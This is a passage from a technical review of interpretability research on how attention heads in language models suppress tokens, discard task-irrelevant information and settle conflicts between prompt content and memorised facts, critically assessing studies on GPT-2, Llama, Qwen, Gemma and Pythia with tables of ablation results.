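Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. For 96%, a query made from a token's unembedding vector matches that token's own key better than any other key. McDougall and colleagues then kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the tokens it attends to, and only for the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. This reduced head reproduced 76.9% of the original's direct effect on the model's predictions. The team can't yet say exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

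The head forms its query from the last token's state, which already contains the current prediction. This is good evidence that the last token's state controls what the head suppresses, as the switching claim requires. But the head suppresses a prediction because it repeats something in the text, regardless of whether the prediction suits the task.

### Brakes in few-shot prompts

Gao and Gao found a similar but much larger group of heads in Qwen3-4B and called them brakes. They removed heads one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal raised the margin. Removing the top 24 together on new prompts raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads.

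Each brake is weak alone, and removing the strongest raised the margin by only 0.13 nats. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing any single head in the tested layers changed the margin by at most 0.12 nats, but removing the 24 highest-ranked brakes together raised it by 1.90 nats.

Without the brakes, Qwen3-4B was biased toward whichever label came last. The readers already have this bias, since their match scores rise by 0.5–0.85 nats from the first label to the last. Gao and Gao conclude that the brakes correct for the order of the demonstrations.

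The brakes probably do more than correct this bias. If that were all they did, and the latest label is right about half the time, pushing it down should help about as often as it hurts, so removing the brakes should barely change the average margin. The margin instead rises by 1.39 nats, which suggests that the brakes also push down the right label wherever it appeared. Copy suppression would have this effect, because the readers promote a label that already occurs in the prompt. Confirming that would require testing the brakes' queries in the same way as the GPT-2 head's.

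It is also unclear how training produces the brakes. Gao and Gao expected that fine-tuning on prompts with many demonstrations would strengthen them, because a bias toward the latest label reduces accuracy more on those prompts. After 400 steps, removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats, compared with 1.44 nats after the same fine-tuning with few demonstrations. The damage from removing the readers roughly tripled in both cases.

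### Brakes on the meaning of a label

When the labels are real words, the model has two sources of evidence. If sentences about animals have the label *animal* and sentences about food have the label *food*, the demonstrations and the words' meanings agree. If the labels are swapped, they conflict. Gao and Gao ran each prompt both ways and split the margins into two parts:

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{normal}} + M_{\text{swapped}}}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{M_{\text{normal}} - M_{\text{swapped}}}{2}$$

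$R$ is the part that follows the demonstrations, and $P$ is the part that follows the meaning of the words. The last row of the table is the sum of the increases in $P$ from removing heads one at a time, counting only heads with a clear effect. It measures how strongly those heads hold down $P$.

| Qwen3 model size | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with swapped labels (nats) | −0.03 | +0.14 | +0.35 | +1.05 |
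| Follows demonstrations, $R$ | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Follows meaning, $P$ | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Heads that hold down meaning | 23 | 24 | 54 | 74 |
| Their summed effect on $P$ | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |

Larger models are better at following swapped labels. Gao and Gao attribute this to stronger readers and to brakes that hold word meaning down further. The figures support the first explanation better than the second. The brakes' total effect grew, but so did the part of the margin that follows meaning. The brakes' effect was 1.6 times as large as that part in the smallest model and 1.3–1.4 times as large in the others, so it grew no faster. Gao and Gao also tested 640 heads in each of the two larger models but only 288 in each of the smaller ones, and testing more heads would by itself raise the totals.

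In the instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model, $R$ rose to 7.30 nats and $P$ to 6.75. When Gao and Gao removed the heads in layers 16 to 27 that were not among the 189 they had identified, $P$ rose by 4.9 nats, compared with about 2 in the base model. They conclude that instruction tuning added braking, but the increase was roughly three-quarters of $P$ in both models.

The result in the tuned model also helps show what the brakes respond to. Removing these heads changed $R$ by only −0.27 nats. Adding and subtracting the two changes shows that the margin rose by 4.7 nats with normal labels and fell by 5.2 with swapped ones. The heads therefore held down the influence of word meaning almost equally whether it agreed with the demonstrations or contradicted them, whereas a filter for task relevance should have acted mainly when they conflicted.

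### Answers the model has already given

A model that is asked for three Chinese cities and has already written "Beijing" must name two others without repeating it. It could retrieve only new cities, or retrieve them all and then push Beijing down. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* reports evidence for the second method in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on questions about a country's cities, a musician's songs and an actor's films. The analysis includes only cases in which all three answers were correct. Llama met this condition for 73% of the countries but only 13% of the musicians and 15% of the actors.

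The researchers multiplied each layer's outputs at the last token by the unembedding vectors to see which words those outputs promoted. In the middle layers, attention mostly promoted the subject, here China. From the middle layers on, the MLPs promoted all three answers, including those already given. From about layer 28 of 32, both attention and the MLPs pushed down the answers already given. In the final layers, both promoted the answers again, especially those not yet given.

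They then split the attention output by source token. The part from earlier answers lowered those answers' logits.

MLPs can't read other positions, so the researchers tested them by blocking attention. They set the last token's attention to chosen tokens to zero in every layer and measured how the MLPs' outputs changed:

- **Earlier answers blocked.** The MLPs suppressed those answers less, so their suppression depends on what attention brings to the last token. They also promoted the new answers less, which means that earlier answers help the model recall further ones.
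- **The last token's attention to itself blocked.** The MLPs promoted all three answers more, especially the one due next. The researchers suggest that the MLPs were compensating for the missing attention, which normally promotes the answers in the final layers.

The evidence therefore indicates that the suppression comes from the last token attending to the earlier answers rather than to itself. The blocking test measures the MLPs' outputs, so it doesn't show whether the model would have repeated Beijing.

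Copy suppression could produce this behaviour without any information about the task, since Beijing is strongly predicted and already appears in the text. Copy suppression helps when the task is to list different cities and hurts when the right answer is a label from the prompt.

### When other components compensate

The compensation described in the first section makes it hard to measure either promotion or suppression. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the model's preference for Mary fell by only 5%, because other heads took over.

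McDougall and colleagues found that the negative heads account for 39% of this compensation. Once the name movers stop predicting "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress, so they lower its logit less. Backup heads normally attend less to a name that the name movers are copying, but when the name movers are removed, they attend to it more and copy it themselves.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text in several model families. They define it as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the removed head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in late layers showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete. It also varied so much from token to token that it sometimes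 exceeded the contribution that was removed.

The division by $\rho$ before the model computes its scores may account for 30% of the effect. Suppose the right token's logit is 15 and removing a head takes away 0.5. If the final state was 2% larger before the removal than after it, dividing by the smaller $\rho$ multiplies the remaining 14.5 by 1.02, which gives 14.79. The logit falls by only 0.21, although no other head or MLP has changed its output.

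Heads that suppress tokens can also compensate for one another. If one of GPT-2's two negative heads stops lowering a token, the token stays strongly predicted, so the other head suppresses it more. Removing one head at a time can therefore underestimate suppression, which may partly explain why individual suppressing components look so weak.

### When later layers erase what earlier ones wrote

The formula at the start of this section is the basis of direct logit attribution, which measures each component by the logits its output would produce by itself. This can mislead if a later layer removes that output. For example, if one component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later one removes 0.7 of it, direct logit attribution would show a strong promoter and a strong suppressor, although together they add only 0.3.

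Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found that six of the eight heads in the third layer of a four-layer model removed about 91% of what one head in the first layer had written. When they kept that head's output out of the values these six read, 91% of it remained after the third layer's attention, compared with 12% normally.

In the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the first-layer head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top" when measured by direct logit attribution. Giving that head unrelated text as input barely changed the result, so it couldn't have been using the sentence to choose the word. The same method would make the six erasing heads look as if they were suppressing "bottom", when they were removing the first-layer head's output. On ordinary text, they cancelled an average of 61% of the effect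 attributed to that head.

The layer-by-layer results in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* depend on the same method. General erasure is unlikely to explain them fully, because the late layers pushed down the answers already given but not the new ones. The figures for Gao and Gao's brakes come from removing heads and running the rest of the model, so they include any later erasure, though compensation for the missing heads can still distort them. Janiak and colleagues recommend using activation patching alongside direct logit attribution and testing on prompts with different right answers.

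### Does suppression depend on the task?

McDougall and colleagues considered two main explanations for the GPT-2 head they studied. The first is that the head calibrates the model by spreading its predictions more evenly. Removing the head's direct effect changed the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. The second is that the head corrects crude copying by earlier heads, which tend to predict a word will appear again just because it has appeared once. They could not determine which explanation is right, but neither involves recognising what a particular task requires.

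The head behaves the same way on repeated sequences of random tokens, which have no meaning. It pushes down the token that an induction head would copy. Of all the heads in GPT-2 small, it scored highest on both this test and the test with names. McDougall and colleagues warn that a head can seem to follow a task-specific algorithm when it is carrying out a more general one.

The best evidence of task-dependent suppression comes from an arithmetic task. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) tested Gemma-2 9B on prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", for which the right answer is 7. With sixteen demonstrations, the model answered correctly 86% of the time.

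Six heads that attend from the final equals sign to the answers in the demonstrations were central to this. When Ye and colleagues replaced their outputs with those from a run on ordinary addition, accuracy fell to 0% and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect.

Researchers tested what each head contributes by adding its output at the last token of a simpler prompt, such as "2=2, 3=". If $x$ is the model's normal answer, one head promoted $x+1$, another promoted every digit above $x$, a third suppressed $x-1$, and a fourth suppressed $x$. Nine heads together produced the full add-one rule.

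The replacement test doesn't show that the model needs the two suppressing heads in this list, because they were not among the original six. But one of the original six also suppressed $x$ when the demonstrations were off by one in either direction. When the demonstrations were off by two, that head mainly pushed the answer two places up or down, so its effect depends on the rule in the prompt.

Here the model suppresses 6 because the demonstrations make it wrong, not because it is the leading prediction or has appeared before. The last token relies on earlier tokens to work out the correction. Ye and colleagues propose that the model records at each demonstration answer how that answer differs from the expected sum, and that the six heads carry this information to the final equals sign.

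## Does the last token discard information about other tasks?

The components described so far suppress particular answers. *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader kind of suppression, in which the last token's state starts out with information for many possible tasks and demonstrations make the model remove whatever the current task does not need. The experiments show that demonstrations make the task-related part of the state stand out, and that certain heads contribute to this. But most of the results would look the same if those heads strengthened the task-related part and left the rest in place.

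### Many possible answers in one state

When the prompt is only "Donald Trump, label:", the model continues with "President". If the task is to give the person's sex, the right answer is "Male", but nothing in the prompt indicates that task. Cho and colleagues suppose that the state at the final colon contains both answers, each in its own set of directions, and that demonstrations remove the directions the task doesn't require.

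Yang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the right label scored highest in the whole vocabulary. By this standard, Llama 3.2-1B averaged 1% on six classification datasets without demonstrations and 71% with eight. A model that scores near zero may still be able to tell a good review from a bad one but continue with a word that isn't one of the labels. They attribute most of this failure to weak task recognition, meaning that the model does not settle on the allowed labels.

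### A filter at the last token

If irrelevant information is what gets in the way, removing it by hand should help even without demonstrations. Cho and colleagues tested this by inserting a small trainable filter after one layer, at the last token only:

$$h' = (h\,W_{\text{enc}} + b)\,W_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is the last token's state, which has 2,048 numbers in Llama 3.2-1B. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ compresses it to $r$ numbers, $b$ is a constant offset, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ expands the result back to full length. When $r$ is small, the filter discards most of the original state. The researchers trained the filter on 2,048 labelled examples without demonstrations, kept the model fixed, and tested on 512 other examples.

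They also stopped the last token from attending to earlier tokens in every layer after the filter, so the model had to answer from the filtered state alone. Otherwise, a later head could attend to "Donald Trump" and retrieve what the filter had removed.

On SST-2, a set of film-review excerpts labelled positive or negative, Llama 3.2-1B scored 4.5% without a filter. Even a filter with $r = 2$ greatly improved accuracy, and Cho and colleagues report large gains from filters that keep only 0.7% of the dimensions. The last token's state therefore contained the review's sentiment before the model had seen any demonstrations.

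It is less clear that removal caused the improvement, because the filter can also add information. The offset adds the same vector, $b\,W_{\text{dec}}$, to every filtered state, much as a task vector would. $W_{\text{dec}}$ can also store which words to use as labels. Cho and colleagues took a filter trained on "positive" and "negative" and retrained it to answer "A" and "B". Retraining both matrices gave 88% accuracy, retraining only $W_{\text{dec}}$ gave 84%, and retraining only $W_{\text{enc}}$ gave 0%. A film review doesn't indicate that praise should be labelled "A", so $W_{\text{dec}}$ must have supplied that link. Cho and colleagues conclude that $W_{\text{enc}}$ extracts the sentiment and $W_{\text{dec}}$ maps it to a label, which matches the separation between verdict and wording that Tao and colleagues found.

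Cho and colleagues confirmed that the filter discards much of the variation in the original states, but this removal may not have been necessary, because adding the recognition heads' outputs restored few-shot accuracy without any filter. A fairer test would compare the filter with an intervention that adds the same vectors but leaves the original state intact.

### Eccentricity and covariance flux

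Cho and colleagues then looked for signs that demonstrations have a similar effect in an unmodified model. For each layer and number of demonstrations, they collected the last token's states from 1,024 prompts and calculated their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the states vary from prompt to prompt. Its eigenvalues, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, give the amount of variation along each principal direction. They used two measures:

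$$\text{eccentricity} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i \lambda_i}, \qquad \text{covariance flux} = \frac{\lVert W^\top \Sigma\, W \rVert_*}{\lVert \Sigma \rVert_*}$$

Eccentricity is the share of total variance that lies along the direction of greatest variance. Covariance flux compares the total variance after the states pass through a filter with the total before. The filter, $W = W_{\text{enc}}W_{\text{dec}}$ with $r = 8$, is the one trained at that layer without demonstrations. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which for a covariance matrix equals the total variance.

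The researchers interpret eccentricity as the amount of information removed, and flux as a check that the model kept the right part. Flux isn't strictly a share, because training can make the filter enlarge or shrink whatever passes through it. Flux is therefore more useful for comparing different numbers of demonstrations at the same layer than for comparing layers.

In the later layers of Llama 3.2-1B, flux on SST-2 rose with the number of demonstrations and levelled off when accuracy did. Eccentricity first fell, then rose to about 60%. In layer 13, positive and negative reviews differed mainly along the third-largest direction without demonstrations, but along the largest direction with four, when eccentricity was at its lowest. Cho and colleagues conclude that the first few demonstrations shrink a dominant direction unrelated to sentiment. On MR, another set of film reviews, sentiment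 was already the largest direction even without demonstrations, and eccentricity rose without first falling.

Amplification alone could also make eccentricity dip and then rise. Suppose the variation is 1 along the sentiment direction, 5 along an irrelevant one, and 4 spread over many others. Eccentricity is then 5/10, or 50%. If the sentiment variation grows to 5 and nothing else changes, eccentricity falls to 5/14, or 36%. If it grows to 15, eccentricity rises to 15/24, or 63%. Flux through a filter that passes only sentiment would rise throughout, even though the model removed nothing.

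Yang and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the removal study, describe a similar change as addition. When they added the outputs of recognition heads to an earlier state, that state pointed more towards the space spanned by the label vectors.

To test whether the last token literally loses information about other tasks, one could give the model demonstrations about people's sex, then train a probe to recover their professions from the last token's state. If the demonstrations had removed that information, the probe should do worse than it does without them. Eccentricity and flux don't show whether the information was removed, because a probe can often recover a property that accounts for very little of the total variation.

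### Can a model do the task without the concentration?

Cho and colleagues also tested prompts with written instructions, random labels, and demonstrations that never showed the right label. The table shows Llama 3.2-1B's accuracy on MR. One instruction was to predict the sentiment, and the other also named the two labels.

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Eccentricity |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.0 | Low |
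| Instruction | 42.2 | About the same as with no demonstrations |
| Instruction naming the labels | 46.7 | About the same as with no demonstrations |
| Eight demonstrations, right label absent | 44.9 | Higher than with normal labels |
| Eight demonstrations, random labels | 88.8 | Lower than with normal labels |
| Eight demonstrations, normal labels | 90.2 | High |

The instruction that named the labels gave similar accuracy to the demonstrations without the right label, but only the demonstrations concentrated the states. In Qwen 2.5-3B, the instruction reached 84% and eight demonstrations reached 91%. Cho and colleagues report the same pattern in the measures for their other models, and they infer that instructions work through a different mechanism. A model can therefore also settle on one task among many without the concentration that is supposed to show that it has removed information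 about the others.

High eccentricity didn't guarantee accuracy either, since it was highest when the right label was absent. Cho and colleagues suggest that showing fewer labels narrows the task, so the model treats more information as redundant. In support, they found a weaker effect in tasks with more than two labels.

### Finding and removing denoising heads

To find the heads behind the concentration, Cho and colleagues zeroed one head at a time in prompts with eight demonstrations and measured the last token's states again at the end of that head's layer. They called a head a denoising head if removing it lowered the flux noticeably, with the threshold set at a 5% drop for the ablation tests. They didn't use eccentricity to select heads, because a helpful head can lower eccentricity at first, as the dip on SST-2 suggests.

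Llama 3.2-1B has denoising heads in almost every layer, but they outnumber heads with the opposite effect only from the middle layers on. The denoising heads rarely overlap with induction heads, which the researchers take to be the heads that attend most to the demonstrations' labels. Most denoising heads work on only one dataset, but a few work on several.

The clearest test is a prompt in which no demonstration has the right label, since the model then can't copy the answer. In a two-class task, all eight demonstrations have the same wrong label. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over the six datasets, except for the 13-billion-parameter model, which the researchers tested only on SST-2. "Random" means removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from each layer.

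| Model | Layers searched | No demonstrations | Label absent: all heads | Without denoising heads | Without random heads | Label present: all heads | Without denoising heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 16 of 16 | 1.0 | 14.5 | 1.1 | 10.7 | 73.4 | 56.5 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3-8B | 7 of 32 | 7.7 | 21.7 | 7.5 | 18.9 | 80.5 | 75.1 | 79.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 18 of 36 | 13.4 | 23.5 | 11.6 | 26.8 | 76.4 | 70.3 | 76.4 |
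| Qwen 2.5-3B Instruct | 18 of 36 | 24.3 | 48.7 | 37.5 | 46.3 | 78.9 | 77.5 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3-13B Instruct | 13 of 55 | 63.5 | 29.6 | 10.4 | 32.1 | 77.3 | 72.2 | 81.2 |

In the first three models, when the label was absent, removing the denoising heads lowered accuracy to roughly its level without demonstrations. These heads therefore seem to account for most of the demonstrations' benefit when copying fails. When the label was present, removing them caused a large drop in accuracy only in Llama 3.2-1B.

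The effect was weakest in Qwen 2.5-3B Instruct. With the label present, removing its denoising heads lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, which was not clearly more than removing random heads did. With the label absent, the model still did much better than without demonstrations. (The study's table lists this model's average without demonstrations as 13.4%, but that is the base model's figure, and the six individual scores average 24.3%.) The researchers searched only some layers of the larger models and may have missed heads, but that doesn't readily explain the difference between the two Qwen models, since they searched half the layers in both.

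The averages for Llama 3.2-1B also depend heavily on one dataset. On MR, removing the denoising heads lowered accuracy from 44.9% to 1.3% when the label was absent, which accounts for over half of the total drop. On three other datasets, accuracy was already below 3% before the removal. In Llama 3-13B Instruct, demonstrations without the right label lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 63.5% to 29.6%.

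Removing random heads is a useful control for the number of heads removed, but it doesn't show how the denoising heads work. Cho and colleagues selected the denoising heads using a filter trained to produce the right labels, so any head that helps distinguish the classes could qualify, whether it removes irrelevant information or adds relevant information.

### When the right label is missing

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) attributes failures on such prompts to promotion, in which the model treats the labels it has seen as the complete list of possible answers. In one test, all eight demonstrations had the label "cat" and the query described a dog. Six models with up to 8 billion parameters preferred "dog" to "cat" at most 12% of the time. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42% when one of the eight labels was "dog" and 0% when none was.

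The promotion occurs even when the labels vary. When the labels came from five nonsense words, four models gave those words a combined 42–67% of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%.

Liu also converted Llama 3.2-1B's intermediate states into word scores. When all the labels were "cat", "dog" scored higher than "cat" in nearly every case at layers 9 to 11, but in none by layer 14. This suggests that the right answer was present and later layers overrode it. But every query in this analysis described a dog, so the result would look the same if the middle layers just favoured the word "dog".

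The two studies are compatible, because denoising heads could help build up the right answer in the middle layers and heads that copy labels could then outweigh it. Several of the denoising heads in Llama 3.2-1B are in layer 9, where Liu could already read the right answer. This can only work for familiar labels, though. If every demonstration in the cooking prompt had the label *foo*, nothing in the prompt would show that a film review should be labeled *bar*.

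### What do the denoising heads read?

One of the denoising heads in layer 9 works on several datasets. Apart from the attention sink, it attends from the last token almost entirely to the words of the query. In film reviews, it attends more to the words that express sentiment. Cho and colleagues call this local re-encoding.

Attending to those words again would strengthen the sentiment in the last token's state. In an appendix, Cho and colleagues describe the head as amplifying task-related information and so making the rest relatively weaker. Since the model rescales the state before each layer uses it, this could affect the answer much as removing the other information would. But that information would still be there for later layers to use. To remove it, a head would have to add its negative to the state, and attention patterns can't show whether a head does this.

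Selective reading would still be a form of gatekeeping. Cho and colleagues propose that the last token's state encodes what the task needs, and that the head's query uses this to find the relevant words. They support this with examples of attention patterns, but they did not test whether changing the query moves the attention. One could test this by inserting the head's query from a prompt about news topics into a prompt about sentiment. Sen Sharma and colleagues used a similar method with filter heads.

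The last token must also get information about the task from the demonstrations. Cho and colleagues found a possible source of this information in Llama 3.2-1B, a head in layer 6. Removing it sharply lowered accuracy. The head attends from the final colon to the earlier colons, where the model has already formed answers for the previous lines. They suggest that it works like a built-in task vector. However, Cho, Kato and colleagues found that ablating the links between colons had little effect on Llama 3 8B. This route may matter more in the smaller model, or the head may have another function.

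In the label lookup that Gao and Gao describe, some of the heads also read the query's words, but the model doesn't need to remove anything from the query's representation to do the lookup.

### Tasks with a different answer for every input

Cho and colleagues repeated the filter experiment on a task of naming a country's capital. No filter, even a large one, improved on the unfiltered model, whereas a small filter helped when the task was to name a person's profession. Demonstrations also raised eccentricity for professions, as usual, but never for capitals.

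They explain this by the number of inputs that share an answer. Many people are nurses, so the model can discard who the person is once it has computed the profession. Each capital belongs to one country, so the answer still identifies the input. On this view, the removal account does not apply to one-to-one tasks. But demonstrations also help with capitals, and the model could instead respond to a country's name with its continent or currency. Something other than removal must therefore determine which kind of answer it gives.

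The filter may also have failed because the researchers had cut the last token off from the country's name in all later layers, and the model may need to read the name again to retrieve the capital. A large enough filter should in principle be able to help. If $r$ is as large as the state, the filter can leave the state unchanged and use its offset to add a constant vector, and Todd and colleagues found that adding a function vector can make a model name capitals. Repeating the experiment while letting the last token read the country's name in later layers would help separate the two explanations.

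In English-to-Chinese translation, like on SST-2, eccentricity fell and then rose when demonstrations were added, but Cho and colleagues could not find a linear filter that worked for translation. They suspect that the possible translations do not lie in a flat space that such a filter could isolate.

Cho and colleagues cite Dong and colleagues as reaching a similar conclusion about one-to-one tasks, but the two groups describe different limits. Dong and colleagues' task vectors failed on two-way rules but could capitalise letters, although every letter has its own capital. So a single vector at the last token can specify some tasks in which every input has a different answer.

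## What settles a conflict between the prompt and the model's memory?

Suppose a prompt reads "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". A model that has learned the real capital can answer *London*, from the prompt, or *Warsaw*, from memory. Either answer has to reach the final colon, where some attention heads bring in mainly the prompt's answer and others mainly the remembered one. In ordinary prompts, these opposing contributions seem to add together, and the stronger side determines the answer. But in several models, researchers have also found a single direction in the last token's state that can determine which source the model uses.

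### One head can change the answer

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts like the one above. Pythia-1.4B gave the false capital 26% of the time and the memorised one 43%.

To find the heads responsible, they used direct logit attribution to compare how much each head raised the logit of *Warsaw* relative to that of *London*. They then multiplied the values of promising heads by different constants and kept the most effective head of each kind. When they multiplied one memory head's values by −0.7, the model gave the false capital 86.2% of the time and the memorised one 4%.

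Multiplying by zero would remove the head's effect, so multiplying by −0.7 goes further and reverses it. If the head normally adds 1 nat to Warsaw's lead, this intervention reduces the lead by 1.7 nats. The result shows that changing one head is enough to change the outcome, but it exaggerates how much the head normally contributes.

The opposite change was much harder to produce. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that adjusting attention may not be enough, because MLPs also store facts.

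The memory head is also quite specialised, as the directions it writes most strongly correspond mostly to geographical words. On CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many domains, rescaling the same heads lowered the shares of both memorised and in-context answers.

Yu and colleagues also found that the model answered from memory more often when the country was common in the training data. This effect disappeared when they reversed the memory head. Frequency may act through that head, or the reversal may be strong enough to outweigh the effect of frequency.

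### Memory heads and context heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, extended this from single heads to groups of heads, which they called memory heads and context heads. They first traced how each answer reaches the last token in GPT-2 XL by blocking that token's attention to one part of the prompt at a time, over about nine layers. They used only questions that the model could answer correctly without the false statement.

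In the early and middle layers, the last token depended on the question, first on the relation ("capital") and then on the country. In later layers, when the model was answering from memory, blocking attention to *London* made *Warsaw* more likely, while blocking attention to the first *Poland* made *Warsaw* less likely. So the memorised answer comes through the country's name and the false answer through *London* itself.

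When the prompt contained both a true and a false statement about a country's capital, GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6% of the time. Here it copied the capital from the prompt instead of retrieving it through the country's name, so an answer that agrees with the model's memory doesn't necessarily come from memory.

To find the heads, Jin and colleagues calculated an importance score for each head $h$ and answer $y$:

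$$I_h(y) = \mathbb{E}\,\left| H_h^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(y \mid x)}{\partial H_h} \right|$$

$H_h$ is the head's output and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss when $y$ is the target. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the head were removed. For prompts that the model answered from memory, the measure is the head's score for the memorised answer minus its score for the in-context answer. The subtraction is reversed for prompts answered from context. The top 5% of heads on each measure (60 of the 1,200 in GPT-2 XL) are called memory heads and context heads, respectively.

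Because the score uses an absolute value, it doesn't show whether a head helps or hurts an answer. As a second check, Jin and colleagues converted each head's output at the last token into word scores and looked at whether the top word was the memorised or the in-context answer. The two groups of heads differed clearly in which answer they promoted.

For the intervention, they replaced the gradient score with path patching. To isolate one head's effect, they ran the prompt with an unknown-word token in place of the false capital, then copied that head's output into the original run while holding all other heads at their original outputs. They then removed the heads that worked against the desired source. Across eight models, this raised the use of memory on capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%, and the use of context from 50.3% to 88.8%.

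The table shows the percentage of answers from the desired source before and after removing the heads in three of these models. Jin and colleagues selected the heads using questions about capitals and reused the same heads for questions about official languages.

| Model | Task | Towards memory | Towards context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Capitals | 59.2 → 97.9 | 40.8 → 68.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | Languages | 42.2 → 74.4 | 57.8 → 74.8 |
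| GPT-J | Capitals | 37.5 → 93.3 | 62.5 → 99.3 |
| GPT-J | Languages | 41.5 → 63.3 | 58.5 → 90.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Capitals | 46.3 → 98.1 | 53.7 → 97.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Languages | 18.8 → 73.7 | 80.3 → 99.9 |

These heads generalise better than Yu and colleagues' single head, and they can push the answer strongly in either direction. Jin and colleagues conclude that the conflict arises in the later layers, where the two flows of information merge at the last token. Their results are good evidence of where the answers meet, but they don't show that anything at the last token chooses between them, since removing contributions from one side of a sum would have the same effect.

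### Memory can win by suppression

A head can favour *Warsaw* over *London* by raising *Warsaw*'s score or lowering *London*'s. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) found in *Competition of Mechanisms* that lowering the other word's score matters more in GPT-2 small. Their prompts looked like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and the model preferred the false answer in 96% of cases.

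Two attention heads supplied about 70% of all heads' support for the true answer. They are the two negative heads that Wang and colleagues found, which suppress words the model is about to copy. Both attended to *Google* and lowered its logit, but did little to promote *Apple*. When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%.

They also multiplied these two heads' attention from the last token to *Google* by five, without reducing their attention elsewhere. The true answer then scored higher than the false one in 50% of cases. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the figure from 30% to 50%. A replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), confirmed that the heads that favour the true answer in these two models do so by lowering the false answer's score.

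Neither head needs information about who made the iPhone, and both would presumably have pushed down the true answer too if the prompt had contained it. Calling them "memory heads" would be misleading, although a method that measures only the difference between the two answers would label them that way. By contrast, the brakes on word meaning in few-shot prompts hold down what the model learned in training.

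### Does a head keep the same role?

The names also suggest that a head's role is fixed. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) states this assumption as a hypothesis to test, namely that every head with a significant effect on the conflict supports either the fact or the false answer.

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) varied how persuasive the context was. Some prompts contained one false sentence, as in the earlier studies, and others contained a coherent paragraph supporting the false answer. They removed one head at a time from Gemma-2B and measured how each answer's probability changed. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the in-context answer when the prompt had a single false sentence.

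| Change in probability | Layer 8, head 0 | Layer 15, head 6 | Layer 9, head 3 | Layer 13, head 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context answer, false sentence | +0.18 | +0.16 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| In-context answer, false paragraph | +0.04 | +0.08 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Memorised answer, false sentence | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Memorised answer, false paragraph | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.07 |

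Two of the four heads reversed their effect when the context grew from a sentence to a paragraph. This reversal doesn't depend on how the heads are labeled. Li and colleagues call all four context heads, but by Jin and colleagues' definition they start out as memory heads, because removing them helps the model give the in-context answer.

A head can support the model's memorized answer in one prompt and the prompt's answer in another while doing the same thing in both. Suppose that it always copies what the model has stored at the latest mention of Poland. That state might still mostly contain *Warsaw* after one false sentence, but contain *London* after a paragraph about London as Poland's capital. Removing the head would then have opposite effects in the two prompts because of a difference at earlier tokens. Li and colleagues' removal experiments don't distinguish this from a change in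 how the head itself behaves.

They also found that the gains from removing individual heads don't simply add together. With a false paragraph, the target answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the best head raised this to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Each removal changes the input to later layers, so a head that was harmful in the original run may be useful in the modified one.

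Their solution is to run the model twice:

1. Using four examples, score each head by how scaling it up or down changes the desired answer's probability. Discard any head that hurts in any type of prompt, and keep about five of the best.
2. Run the model normally on the new prompt and save these heads' outputs.
3. Run it again, adding a scaled copy of each saved output at its original place.

Changing one head doesn't alter the correction applied to another, because the saved outputs come from the unmodified run. The table shows Gemma-2B's accuracy in per cent when the goal was to answer from memory, averaged over six kinds of fact. "One run" uses the same approach without the saved outputs.

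| Method | No conflict | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Instruction to use memory | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| Jin and colleagues' pruning | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| One run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| Two runs | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |

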